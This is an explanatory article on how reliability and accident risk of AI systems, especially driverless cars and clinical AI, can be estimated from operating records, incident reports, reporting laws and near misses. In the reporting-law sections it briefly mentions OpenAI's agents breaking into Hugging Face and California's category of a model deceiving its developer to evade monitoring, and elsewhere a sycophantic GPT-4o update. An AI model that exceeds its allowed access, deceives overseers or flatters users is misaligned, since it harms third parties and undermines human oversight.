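In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner explain that only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a driverless car's safety, but that this uncertainty is a reason not to allow such use. Companies usually respond by starting with a few cars and adding more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this policy confidence bootstrapping and calculate how quickly a fleet can grow under it.

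They replaced the claim that a car is safe for life with the more modest claim that the fleet will probably have no mishap during its next period of operation. The assessor provides only the prior probability that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. The calculation then assumes the worst case, a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon.

For example, suppose the prior probability that there is no fault is 90%, and the future period is five times as long as the clean record so far. The least favourable fault would have had about a 70% chance of causing no mishap so far. The clean record lowers the probability that it exists from 10% to about 7%. If it does exist, it has an 83% chance of causing a mishap in the coming period, so the overall risk is about 6%.

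Bishop and colleagues define the confidence horizon as the amount of future operation for which a required confidence level can be met. To be 95% confident of no mishaps, an assessor needs a prior probability of 72% for a future period half as long as the past record, 82% for one equally long, and 92% for one five times as long. For a period a hundred times as long, the prior probability must already be almost 95%. Past operation can therefore justify a limited period of further operation, but it adds little confidence about the distant future.

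A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Five trucks that run for two years without a mishap accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which can support 600 more if the prior probability is 92%. Those 600 vehicle-months last ten years if the fleet stays at five trucks, but only about ten months if the owner adds ten trucks a month. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months throughout, which gives the owner more time to react to new evidence.

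The method suits vehicles with simple, well-defined jobs, such as trucks in a mine, where engineers can check a simple emergency-stop system thoroughly. Nobody can plausibly claim that a car in city traffic has a high probability of having no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues suggest claiming confidence in a very low failure rate instead, but their approximation then holds only for a short initial period. In their basic model, a single mishap proves that there is a fault and removes all confidence in further operation. A 95% confidence level also allows up to a one-in-20 chance of a mishap in each period, a risk that falls partly on pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to it.

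### Evidence from earlier versions

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but developers update driverless cars and chat assistants often. If every update erased the record, a company that released a new version each month could never accumulate more than a month of evidence. But always counting the old record in full could let a company use a safe version's record to justify releasing a dangerous new one.

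Zhao and colleagues worked out an intermediate answer. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the calculation again takes the least favourable prior. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support a claim of human-level safety for that version. The new version then needs the following distance of its own to support the same claim:

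| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The old version needed only 69 million miles because the assessor was 90% confident that it met a very strict target, whereas for the new version the assessor has justified only a comparison with the old one. The higher mileage does not by itself justify ignoring the old record and starting again. An assessor with separate evidence that the new version meets the target could use that instead of the comparison.

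A very long clean record for the old version can even increase the distance the new version has to drive. The record suggests that the old version was extremely safe, so any remaining doubt is about whether the update made it worse, and more driving with the old version can't settle that.

The old record can therefore count almost in full only if strong evidence shows that the update did not make dangerous failures more common. One example is an update that changes the route planner but not an independent emergency-braking system, provided that the braking system can handle the new planner's mistakes as well as it handled the old one's. Zhao and colleagues also suggest simulating the new version before release, re-running tests that the old version passed, and restricting what retraining can change. None of these yet provides a general guarantee for a machine-learning system.

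The old record is weak evidence after thorough retraining, a change of architecture or a move to another country. Salako and Muhammad add to this list a change in the threshold at which a monitor intervenes. A lower threshold may reduce misses and increase false alarms, so even the old log's balance between the two no longer applies. It is hard to be 99% sure about an update. For example, OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update to its chat assistant after its tests and a trial with real users had both favoured the new version.

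### Extrapolating a trend

Software engineers can also use evidence from several versions by fitting a reliability growth model. The model fits a curve to the failure times recorded while developers were repairing the software, then extends the curve. If a program had 40 failures in its first year, 20 in its second and 10 in its third, a simple model would predict about five in the fourth.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human safety driver took over from the car. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to plan road tests but not to decide whether a car is safe.

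Their main objection is that a downward trend in failures doesn't mean every update was an improvement. The curve describes the average effect of past changes, but passengers ride in the latest version. If the latest update made the car ten times more dangerous, the forecast would stay the same until failures began occurring sooner than predicted.

This problem affects all software, but retraining makes it worse. When a programmer corrects one faulty line of code, most of the program stays the same. Retraining can change a model's response to any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly, so it is less reasonable to think of each update as removing one fault from a fixed stock.

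The disengagement data are also a poor measure of danger. Some drivers take over because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed. As a car improves, its safety driver may pay less attention or trust it more, which lowers the number of disengagements without making the car safer. A growth model could still supply the prior for a conservative calculation, but engineers would first have to clean the data and show that predictions the model made with very high confidence, such as 99%, had usually been right.

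### Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers

Waymo's records from its driverless taxis are a large-scale example of the data these methods use. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers, a comparison that Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Waymo has since published comparisons over longer distances.

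What such a comparison can settle depends on how common the outcome is. Kalra and Paddock used national rates for human drivers of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table applies these rates to some invented records:

| Distance | Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Invented record | Fleet's rate as a share of the human rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
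| 7.14 million miles | Reported crashes | 13.6 | 5 | 12% to 86% |
| 7.14 million miles | Reported injuries | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5% to 101% |
| 100 million miles | Reported injuries | 77 | 15 | 11% to 32% |
| 100 million miles | Deaths | 1.09 | 1 | 2% to 511% |

Over 7.14 million miles, a large reduction in crashes would be detectable, but even one injury where 5.5 were expected would be only borderline evidence of a reduction in injuries. After 100 million miles, chance could not reasonably explain a large reduction in injuries. The death rate would still be very uncertain, and could be a fiftieth of the human rate or five times the human rate. An assessor could argue that a car with far fewer injury crashes should also have fewer deaths, but this needs evidence that the same kinds of crash cause injuries and deaths.

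The intervals in the table account only for chance. A badly matched benchmark can cause a larger error, and more miles will not reduce it. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on motorways, and drive 80% of their miles on motorways. Their overall rate is 1.6 per million miles. A taxi fleet that drives only in the city and has two injury crashes per million miles would look 25% worse than human drivers, although its rate is half theirs on the same streets.

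Lin and colleagues cite RAVE, a checklist for such studies that includes matching the type of crash, the measure of exposure, the location, the type of road and the driving conditions. Reporting has to match too, because many people never report minor crashes, while a taxi company's sensors will probably record them. Even a well-matched comparison applies only to the places and conditions in which the fleet drove.

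Lin and colleagues also raise the problem of independence, because Waymo has the mileage and sensor records needed for a good comparison but also has an interest in the result. They don't think this is a reason to dismiss the company's analyses, since outsiders working from public crash reports can't calculate a rate without the mileage. They ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

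A comparison that covers several years also combines different software versions. Its average describes the fleet's past performance. How far an assessor can apply it to the current version depends on how confident they can be that no update made the cars worse. Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses, which a later section covers.

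## What incident reports can and cannot measure

Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, and a crash is hard to overlook. For most other machine-learning systems, outsiders have only a list of reported failures and don't know how many failures went unreported or how often people used the system.

### From failure to report

An AI scribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes, falsely recorded that an Australian patient was taking illegal drugs. The case is number 1695 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of cases in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. It appears there only because someone noticed the error, attributed it to the scribe and reported it, and the database's editors accepted the report. If nobody had checked the notes, the false entry would have stayed in the patient's record and the database would not have included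 the case.

A count of reports is therefore the product of six numbers:

reports = exposure × failure rate × *P*(noticed) × *P*(attributed) × *P*(reported) × *P*(accepted)

Each *P* is the share of failures that get through that step, out of those that got through the step before. Suppose a scribe's developer halves its failure rate in a year. Over the same year, doctors use it twice as much, and a simpler form doubles the share of errors they report:

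| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 10 million | 20 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 40% | 40% |
| Attributed to the scribe | 50% | 50% |
| Reported | 10% | 20% |
| Accepted | 50% | 50% |
| Reports in the database | 10 | 20 |

Reports double although the scribe fails half as often. The number of reports can also fall while a system gets worse. If doctors come to trust the scribe and read its notes less carefully, the share of errors they notice might drop from 40% to 10% in the third year. If the failure rate also doubled and nothing else changed, reports would fall from 20 to 10.

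Nobody has measured all these shares for a real system, but there is evidence of losses at several steps. ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety organisation, asked 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Thirty-one per cent had, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages count respondents rather than outputs, so they don't give a failure rate. But if a third of respondents can't tell whether they have seen an error, many errors probably go unnoticed.

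Automated monitors don't report every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors detected.

Errors are hard to attribute to software that only gives advice. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that most electronic health records don't mark which decisions AI informed. A hospital that investigates a wrong diagnosis may therefore not find out that a program suggested it.

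Staff may also notice an error, attribute it correctly and still not report it. According to ECRI, as summarised by TechTarget (2026), reporting systems are too complex and staff fear blame. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its patient-safety concerns for 2026.

### Who reports what

The two best-known public collections rely largely on the press. Anyone can submit a case to the AIID, and its editors decide whether to include it. It counts near misses as well as harm, and an allegation is enough. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news stories about the same event. The OECD calls an event an incident only if it caused actual harm, and a hazard if it could lead to harm. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking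 Ramps Up*, the monitor is mostly automated and added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025.

Two US agencies collect reports that companies must file by law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires vehicle makers and operators to report certain crashes that occur while an automated driving system is on or shortly after it turns off. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if repeated, so these reports include some near misses.

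In August 2026 ECRI began accepting reports of AI errors through its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential channel that it has run since 1972. The network accepts reports of errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, and ECRI publishes a warning if they identify a wider risk.

| Source | Who reports | What triggers a report | What it records | Exposure |
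|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone, usually from news stories | Alleged harm or near harm | Summary, developer, user organisation, people harmed, news links | Unknown |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | News of an AI harm or hazard | Grouped news stories | Unknown |
| NHTSA crash reports | Vehicle makers and operators | Certain crashes involving automated driving | Vehicle, place, circumstances, injuries | Companies know their mileage, but crash reports don't give it |
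| FDA device reports | Mainly manufacturers, also hospitals | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Device, event, outcome | Unknown |
| ECRI network | Clinicians and health organisations | Suspected AI error or unsafe behaviour | The problem and the result of the investigation | Unknown |

A few people submit a large share of the incidents in the AIID. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that seven names accounted for about 70% of the 657 incidents it held in May 2024. One was "Anonymous", which may stand for many people, but four named individuals had submitted almost half of the incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, report that the top submitters are or have been editors of the database. The number of incidents may therefore rise only because an editor had more time to submit them.

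The newspapers and websites that supplied the most stories were also mainly American and British. In AIAAIC, a similar public database, 46.9% of incidents were from the United States. Among organisations using AI, Tesla had the most incidents in the AIID, with 39, but a car crash is much easier to notice and attribute than an unfair loan decision.

Reports can also arrive years late. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police officer who had used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife, based on a news story from October 2022. A chart of incidents by the date they happened will therefore show too few for recent years, and the figures for those years will keep rising as people add old cases.

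That case wasn't a failure of reliability, since the cameras did what their makers designed them to do. Of the five cases on the database's home page later that month, only the one about the medical scribe involved a wrong output. In the other four, people had used AI, or allegedly had, to stalk, to make sexual images without consent or to plan an attack. Such cases belong in a database of harms, but an assessor has to exclude them when estimating how often systems fail at their tasks.

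### How much the records miss

One way to test a record's completeness is to check whether it contains events known from another source. US-listed companies must disclose in their filings anything a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether AI incidents appear in those filings. Of 1,389 incidents that the AIID dated between 2019 and 2026, they could match 307 to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months.

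Company filings described the incident itself in four of 307 cases and only its legal consequences in three, a combined disclosure rate of 2.3% (95% interval 0.9% to 4.6%). In another 278 cases, the filings discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms, and in the remaining 22 they contained nothing related. The few disclosures mostly followed large losses or legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-car business. Severe incidents were not clearly more likely to be disclosed than minor ones, but seven disclosures are too few to settle that.

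Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents without a specific disclosure. They found no missed disclosures, and calculated that the search could have missed them for at most about 7% of the incidents. However, half of those 40 came from the small group of 22, so only 20 checks cover the other 278 incidents, and the upper limit for those is about 14%. Even at that rate, companies would have disclosed only about 46 of the 307 incidents, or 15%.

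The result doesn't show that companies broke the law, because many incidents are too small to matter to investors. It also comes mainly from Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, which account for 238 of the 307 incidents.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, asked an easier question, whether a company's filings mentioned the type of risk at all. They combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into a set of 9,001 incidents, and used language models to classify the incidents and the filings. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after, and in half of these cases neither the earlier nor the later filings mentioned that type of risk. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of social harms, such as damage to the news media or elections. Fewer than 2% of incidents came to light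 through the company's own report, close to Chincholikar and Chawla's figure.

Both comparisons start from incidents already in a public database. They measure how much of one record appears in another, and can't count failures missing from both.

### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate without a measure of how much the systems were used. Santoro explains that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or people may be using AI twice as much.

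He thinks driverless cars are the one field that largely avoids this problem, because regulators can find out how far the cars have driven. That is too optimistic for outsiders, who depend on companies such as Waymo to publish their mileage.

In other fields the right unit is often unclear. Santoro lists three possible denominators for AI in hospitals. Suppose a hospital records 12 harms in a year in which AI may have played a part:

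| Unit of exposure | Number in the year | Harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of an AI model | 600,000 | 2 |
| Every decision in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation | 30,000 | 40 |
| Every patient visit in which any AI was active | 8,000 | 150 |

Model outputs are the most complete measure, but clinicians never see most of them. Counting patient visits is easiest, but it gives the same weight to a visit in which AI tidied an appointment list as to one in which it suggested the diagnosis. Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their records marked them. None of the three rates would show that AI caused the harms, because that requires a comparison with patients treated without it.

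Knowing that a system is widely used isn't enough to calculate an incident rate either. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School estimate that 99% of the largest 500 US companies use software to track job applicants. But nobody knows how many hiring decisions that software influences, because neither the employers nor the vendors have to disclose it.

The numerator also needs a unit. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes in thousands of separate products. Allmendinger and colleagues counted an ongoing episode, together with any later lawsuits, as one incident. Under that rule, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had a huge number of users, would count the same as one car hitting a lamp post. An assessor who divides such a count by the number of conversations gets episodes per conversation, and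 learns little about a user's chance of encountering the failure.

### What one report can establish

A single confirmed report proves that a failure can happen, but no amount of testing without failures can prove that it cannot, as the rule of three shows. The report also gives the circumstances of the failure, which a tester can use to design a new test.

A tester could measure how often errors like the false entry in the Australian patient's notes occur. The tester would play the scribe recordings of several thousand appointments in which nobody mentions illegal drugs, and count how often illegal drugs appear in its notes. The recordings could vary in accent and background noise, and include medicines whose names sound like those of illegal drugs. Because the tester would know how many appointments the scribe had processed, the count would give a failure rate for those conditions.

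*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists other uses for incident reports, including checking whether a safeguard works and helping insurers estimate risks. A report alone can show that a safeguard failed, but an insurer also needs to know how many customers were exposed.

How much a developer can learn from an incident report depends on its detail. Richards and colleagues found that the AIID linked its 962 incidents to 4,743 press reports, with as many as 58 for a single incident. But journalists seldom know why a system failed. In 2023 the AIID's editors began to record official responses from the companies involved, and only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

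A fuller investigation can reveal far more. Richards and colleagues describe Macrae's 2022 analysis of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, in the organisation as well as the technology. He could draw on the published findings of official accident investigators, which aren't available for most AI incidents.

### From reports to a rate

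An assessor who knows how much a system is used can divide the number of reports by the amount of use. If every report is genuine and no failure is counted twice, the result is a lower limit on the failure rate. The assessor can also use these reporting rates to compare versions. Suppose users send 30 valid reports about one version of a chat assistant in 60 million conversations, and 45 about the next version in 150 million. That is 0.5 reports per million conversations for the old version and 0.3 for the new one. If users notice and report the same share of failures in both, the new version fails 40% less often, even though neither figure is the true failure rate.

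That assumption can easily be wrong. People may report more problems in the first weeks after a launch, when they are paying attention, or fewer if the new version's mistakes are harder to spot. A company can check by having staff judge a random sample of conversations from each version. If the sample shows that users report 2% of failures in the old version and 1% in the new one, the true failure rates are 25 per million for the old version and 30 per million for the new one, so the new version is slightly worse.

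When nobody can draw a random sample, two independent lists of the same failures can give an estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If one list has *n*₁ failures, the other has *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

In a hypothetical hospital, staff report 60 errors by an AI scribe in a year, and patients who read their own notes report 40. Twelve errors are on both lists, so staff caught 30% of the errors that patients found. If staff also caught 30% of all errors, there were 200 in total. The two lists together contain 88 different errors, so neither group reported the other 112 or so. Because the overlap is small, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 120 to 265. If the scribe wrote notes for 50,000 appointments, the central estimate is one error per 250 appointments.

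The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period, the same patients and the same definition of an error.
- The hospital can tell when two reports describe the same error.
- An error on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other list.
- Within each list, every error has about the same chance of being reported.

If the hospital fails to match four of the 12 pairs, the overlap drops to eight and the estimated total rises to 300. Differences in severity usually make the estimate too low instead. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, 100 serious and 900 minor, and staff and patients each report half of the serious ones and 2% of the minor ones. Each list will then have about 68 errors, with about 25 on both, and the formula will give a total of about 180 instead of 1,000, because it misses most of the errors that people don't find worth reporting.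 Hospitals can reduce the problem by making separate estimates for serious and minor errors.

The overlap between the AIID and the OECD monitor cannot be used to estimate the total number of AI failures, because both depend on the news. A prominent case is likely to be in both, and a case that no journalist covered is unlikely to be in either. At best, the overlap could be used to estimate how many incidents reached the press.

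### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

Laws can raise the share of failures that companies report. The main ones set different triggers and deadlines:

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
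| EU code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models who sign it | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
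| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Same definition as California | 72 hours |

The AI Act's duty was set to begin on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation came into force six days earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation postpones the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

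Published guides leave some doubt about whether the start date of the reporting duty moved too. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives the original date, which may be outdated, while Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* describes a grace period for monitoring high-risk systems. In practice, the duty is unlikely to produce many reports before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

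The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents under the EU AI Act in September 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, a malfunction may include wrong classifications, a significant drop in accuracy or a system that stops working. But the Act requires providers to report a malfunction only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. The reports go to national authorities, not the public, so outside researchers won't be able to include them in their incident counts.

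Developers of general-purpose models can use the code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act, which have applied since August 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that a developer must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California's law, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

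1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

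Only the fourth covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version applied only to disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The state later adopted California's definition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the RAISE Act's single 72-hour deadline with the tiered deadlines elsewhere. A federal bill that *Congress moves at tech pace* discussed in July 2026 would override the reporting rules in both state laws.

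### Gaps in the laws

These laws apply mostly to severe events, so they will add few cases to the statistics on ordinary failures. They can also leave serious warnings unreported. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, uses the case to argue for wider reporting duties. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with each other.

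GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make a plan to fix the failure and show that they carried it out. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that come forward.

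Vague definitions also weaken incident reporting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of an incident that companies had to report was still unsettled.

Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law selects models by the money and computing power used to train them. A smaller model can do more damage if someone gives it tools and lets it act alone. Developers also can't see most failures of the models they release for anyone to download, so a reporting duty on developers alone will miss those failures. Matias and Zhang add that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

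### The case against wide duties

Wider reporting duties make more work for the companies that write the reports and the officials who read them. Sidhu and colleagues expect the burden to be greatest where people must review each report by hand. A chat service with a billion conversations a day and a minor failure in one of every 100,000 would have 10,000 cases a day. If each report took half an hour, the company would need 625 people working eight hours a day to write them. A regulator with a small staff could easily overlook the few important cases.

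Companies can also respond to a broad reporting duty with reports that contain little information. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an example from cybersecurity research. Companies that warned investors about cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. After US regulators issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whatever their actual exposure, and the warnings became a weaker predictor of breaches.

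The main counterargument is that some harms look trivial one at a time but are serious in total. If a hiring program wrongly rejects one suitable applicant, nobody would call it an incident, but a regulator should know if it wrongly rejects 50,000. The company could check a random sample of decisions and report the number of errors, the size of the sample and the total number of decisions. This would cost far less than reporting each rejection separately, and it would also supply the denominator.

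Sampling works poorly for rare events, so a duty to report each near miss may still be worthwhile for the most dangerous systems. The value of these reports for prediction depends on whether the near misses have the same causes as the accidents regulators want to prevent.

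## Using near misses to estimate accident risk

Near misses happen more often than accidents, so an assessor can measure their rate after far less use of the system. They also show which safeguards worked and which failed. Suppose a program that suggests drug doses proposes ten times the right dose, the pharmacist approves it, and a nurse catches the error. The pharmacist's check failed, and only the nurse's check kept the patient from getting the wrong dose.

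A record that lists only successes and failures can make a space programme with several near misses look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single unusual failure, as *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* points out.

### From near misses to an accident rate

The basic calculation is

accident rate = near-miss rate × chance that such an event ends in harm

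Suppose the program proposes a dangerous dose 20 times per million patient encounters. Pharmacists miss 10% of these errors, and nurses miss 20% of the ones that reach them, so 2% get through to a patient. The estimated rate is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 accidents per million encounters. A million encounters without an accident would show only that the rate is probably below about 3 per million, by the rule of three. (Strictly, the 20 should include the few errors that do cause harm, but at 2% this hardly matters.)

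Most of the uncertainty comes from the 2% chance of harm. If the 2% is right, chance variation in the count of 20, which has a 95% interval of about 12 to 31, puts the accident rate between 0.25 and 0.6 per million. But nurses may check less carefully when they know that a pharmacist has already approved the dose. If they miss 80% of the errors that reach them instead of 20%, the chance of harm is 8% and the accident rate is 1.6 per million. At a 15% chance of harm, the estimate would be 3 per million, no lower than the limit from the clean record.

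Near-miss records are little help in estimating how often the last safeguard fails, because its failures are accidents. To measure the 2% chance that a dangerous error causes harm, an assessor might wait for five accidents among 250 dangerous errors. That would take about 12.5 million encounters, and the uncertainty interval would still run from roughly 0.7% to 4.6%. By then the assessor could estimate the accident rate from the accidents themselves. The method therefore saves time only when the assessor can estimate the chance of harm from other evidence, such as tests of each safeguard, simulations or records of similar systems.

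### Precursors in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated such chances since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Its analysts look for precursors, events that could lead to severe damage to a reactor's core if further safeguards failed. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the method. Analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a problem such as a loss of outside electricity and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. They treat whatever happened as certain, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

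Suppose a plant loses outside power. There might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that all its backup generators fail, a 1 in 50 chance that the other cooling equipment then fails, and a 1 in 5 chance that staff can't restore power in time. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 4 in a million chance of core damage. The NRC estimated the same chance for a real loss of power at the South Texas Project plant in July 2024.

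Sometimes nothing happens except that an inspector finds broken equipment. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) gives the formula for the added risk over the time *T* that the fault lasted:

added risk = (1 − e^(−*f*₁*T*)) − (1 − e^(−*f*₀*T*))

Here *f*₀ is the normal yearly frequency of core damage and *f*₁ is the frequency with the equipment broken. If a broken generator raises the frequency from 1 to 5 in 100,000 a year and stays broken for three months, the added risk is about 1 in 100,000. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, such a fault is a precursor if the added risk is at least one in a million. The agency calls a precursor important if the added risk is at least one in 10,000, and significant if it is at least one in 1,000.

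In the first study, analysts read about 19,400 plant reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures. However, the models for both periods were crude. He also warns against using the reports to judge long-term trends, because the NRC has since changed its models and its rules for selecting events so often.

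The programme also shows why counting near misses isn't enough. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have cut the number of precursors almost in half but the total risk by only about 17%.

Other industries would find this hard to copy. US plants must report safety failures by law, and the NRC has inspectors at every site. Even so, one of the ten precursors in 2024 came from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no event report. *The fair reward problem* (2019) notes that nuclear analysts have mature, detailed models of each plant, which most sectors lack. Nobody has a comparable event tree for how a chat assistant's bad advice leads to an injury, for example. Even the nuclear models have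 gaps. In 1990 the NRC identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that it could not practically analyse.

### Time to collision

Traffic researchers can estimate the chance of harm from how close each near miss came to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their speed and direction. A car 20 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers record the lowest value in each encounter, then extrapolate from these values to estimate the chance of reaching zero, which is a crash.

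Suppose cameras at a junction record 1,000 encounters in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds, 100 in which it fell below one second and 10 in which it fell below half a second. The count falls tenfold with each half-second, so researchers would expect about one encounter to reach a time of zero, which is a crash, over the same period. In practice they fit a curve using extreme-value theory, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast the worst query in a large set.

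The result is sensitive to the slope. If the count fell eightfold with each half-second, there would be about 16 encounters below half a second and two crashes; if it fell twelvefold, there would be about seven encounters and 0.6 crashes. An observed count of ten encounters is compatible with either slope. The researchers can check their forecast against several years of crash records for the junction, but a new kind of vehicle has no such records.

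Time to collision can also be a poor measure of danger. A car following another very closely at the same speed isn't closing the gap, so its time to collision is infinite, although it will probably crash if the car in front brakes hard. Two cars creeping towards each other in a car park may have a time to collision of half a second and risk only a scratch. For paths that cross, researchers often instead use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Neither measure gives the severity of a crash, which depends partly on speed.

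A relation between near misses and accidents measured on human drivers may not apply to driverless cars. A computer that reacts faster than a person might routinely pass at distances that would make a human driver panic, or it might almost always keep long gaps and still fail to detect one pedestrian in 100,000.

### Interventions by safety drivers

When a safety driver takes over from a driverless car, nobody finds out what the car would have done. Engineers can estimate it by counterfactual simulation. They rebuild the scene from the sensor records, let the software keep driving, and model how the other road users would have reacted. If 10 of 500 takeovers end in a simulated collision, the estimated chance of harm without the driver is 2% per takeover.

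Waymo used this method in a 2020 account of 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a safety driver. It counted 47 contacts with vehicles, people or objects, of which 29 happened only in simulation. The simulations more than doubled the number of events available for analysis, but the result depends on how the simulated people behave. If a simulated cyclist always swerves in time, a dangerous situation that led to a takeover will look harmless, so engineers need to repeat each scene with slower and less helpful reactions.

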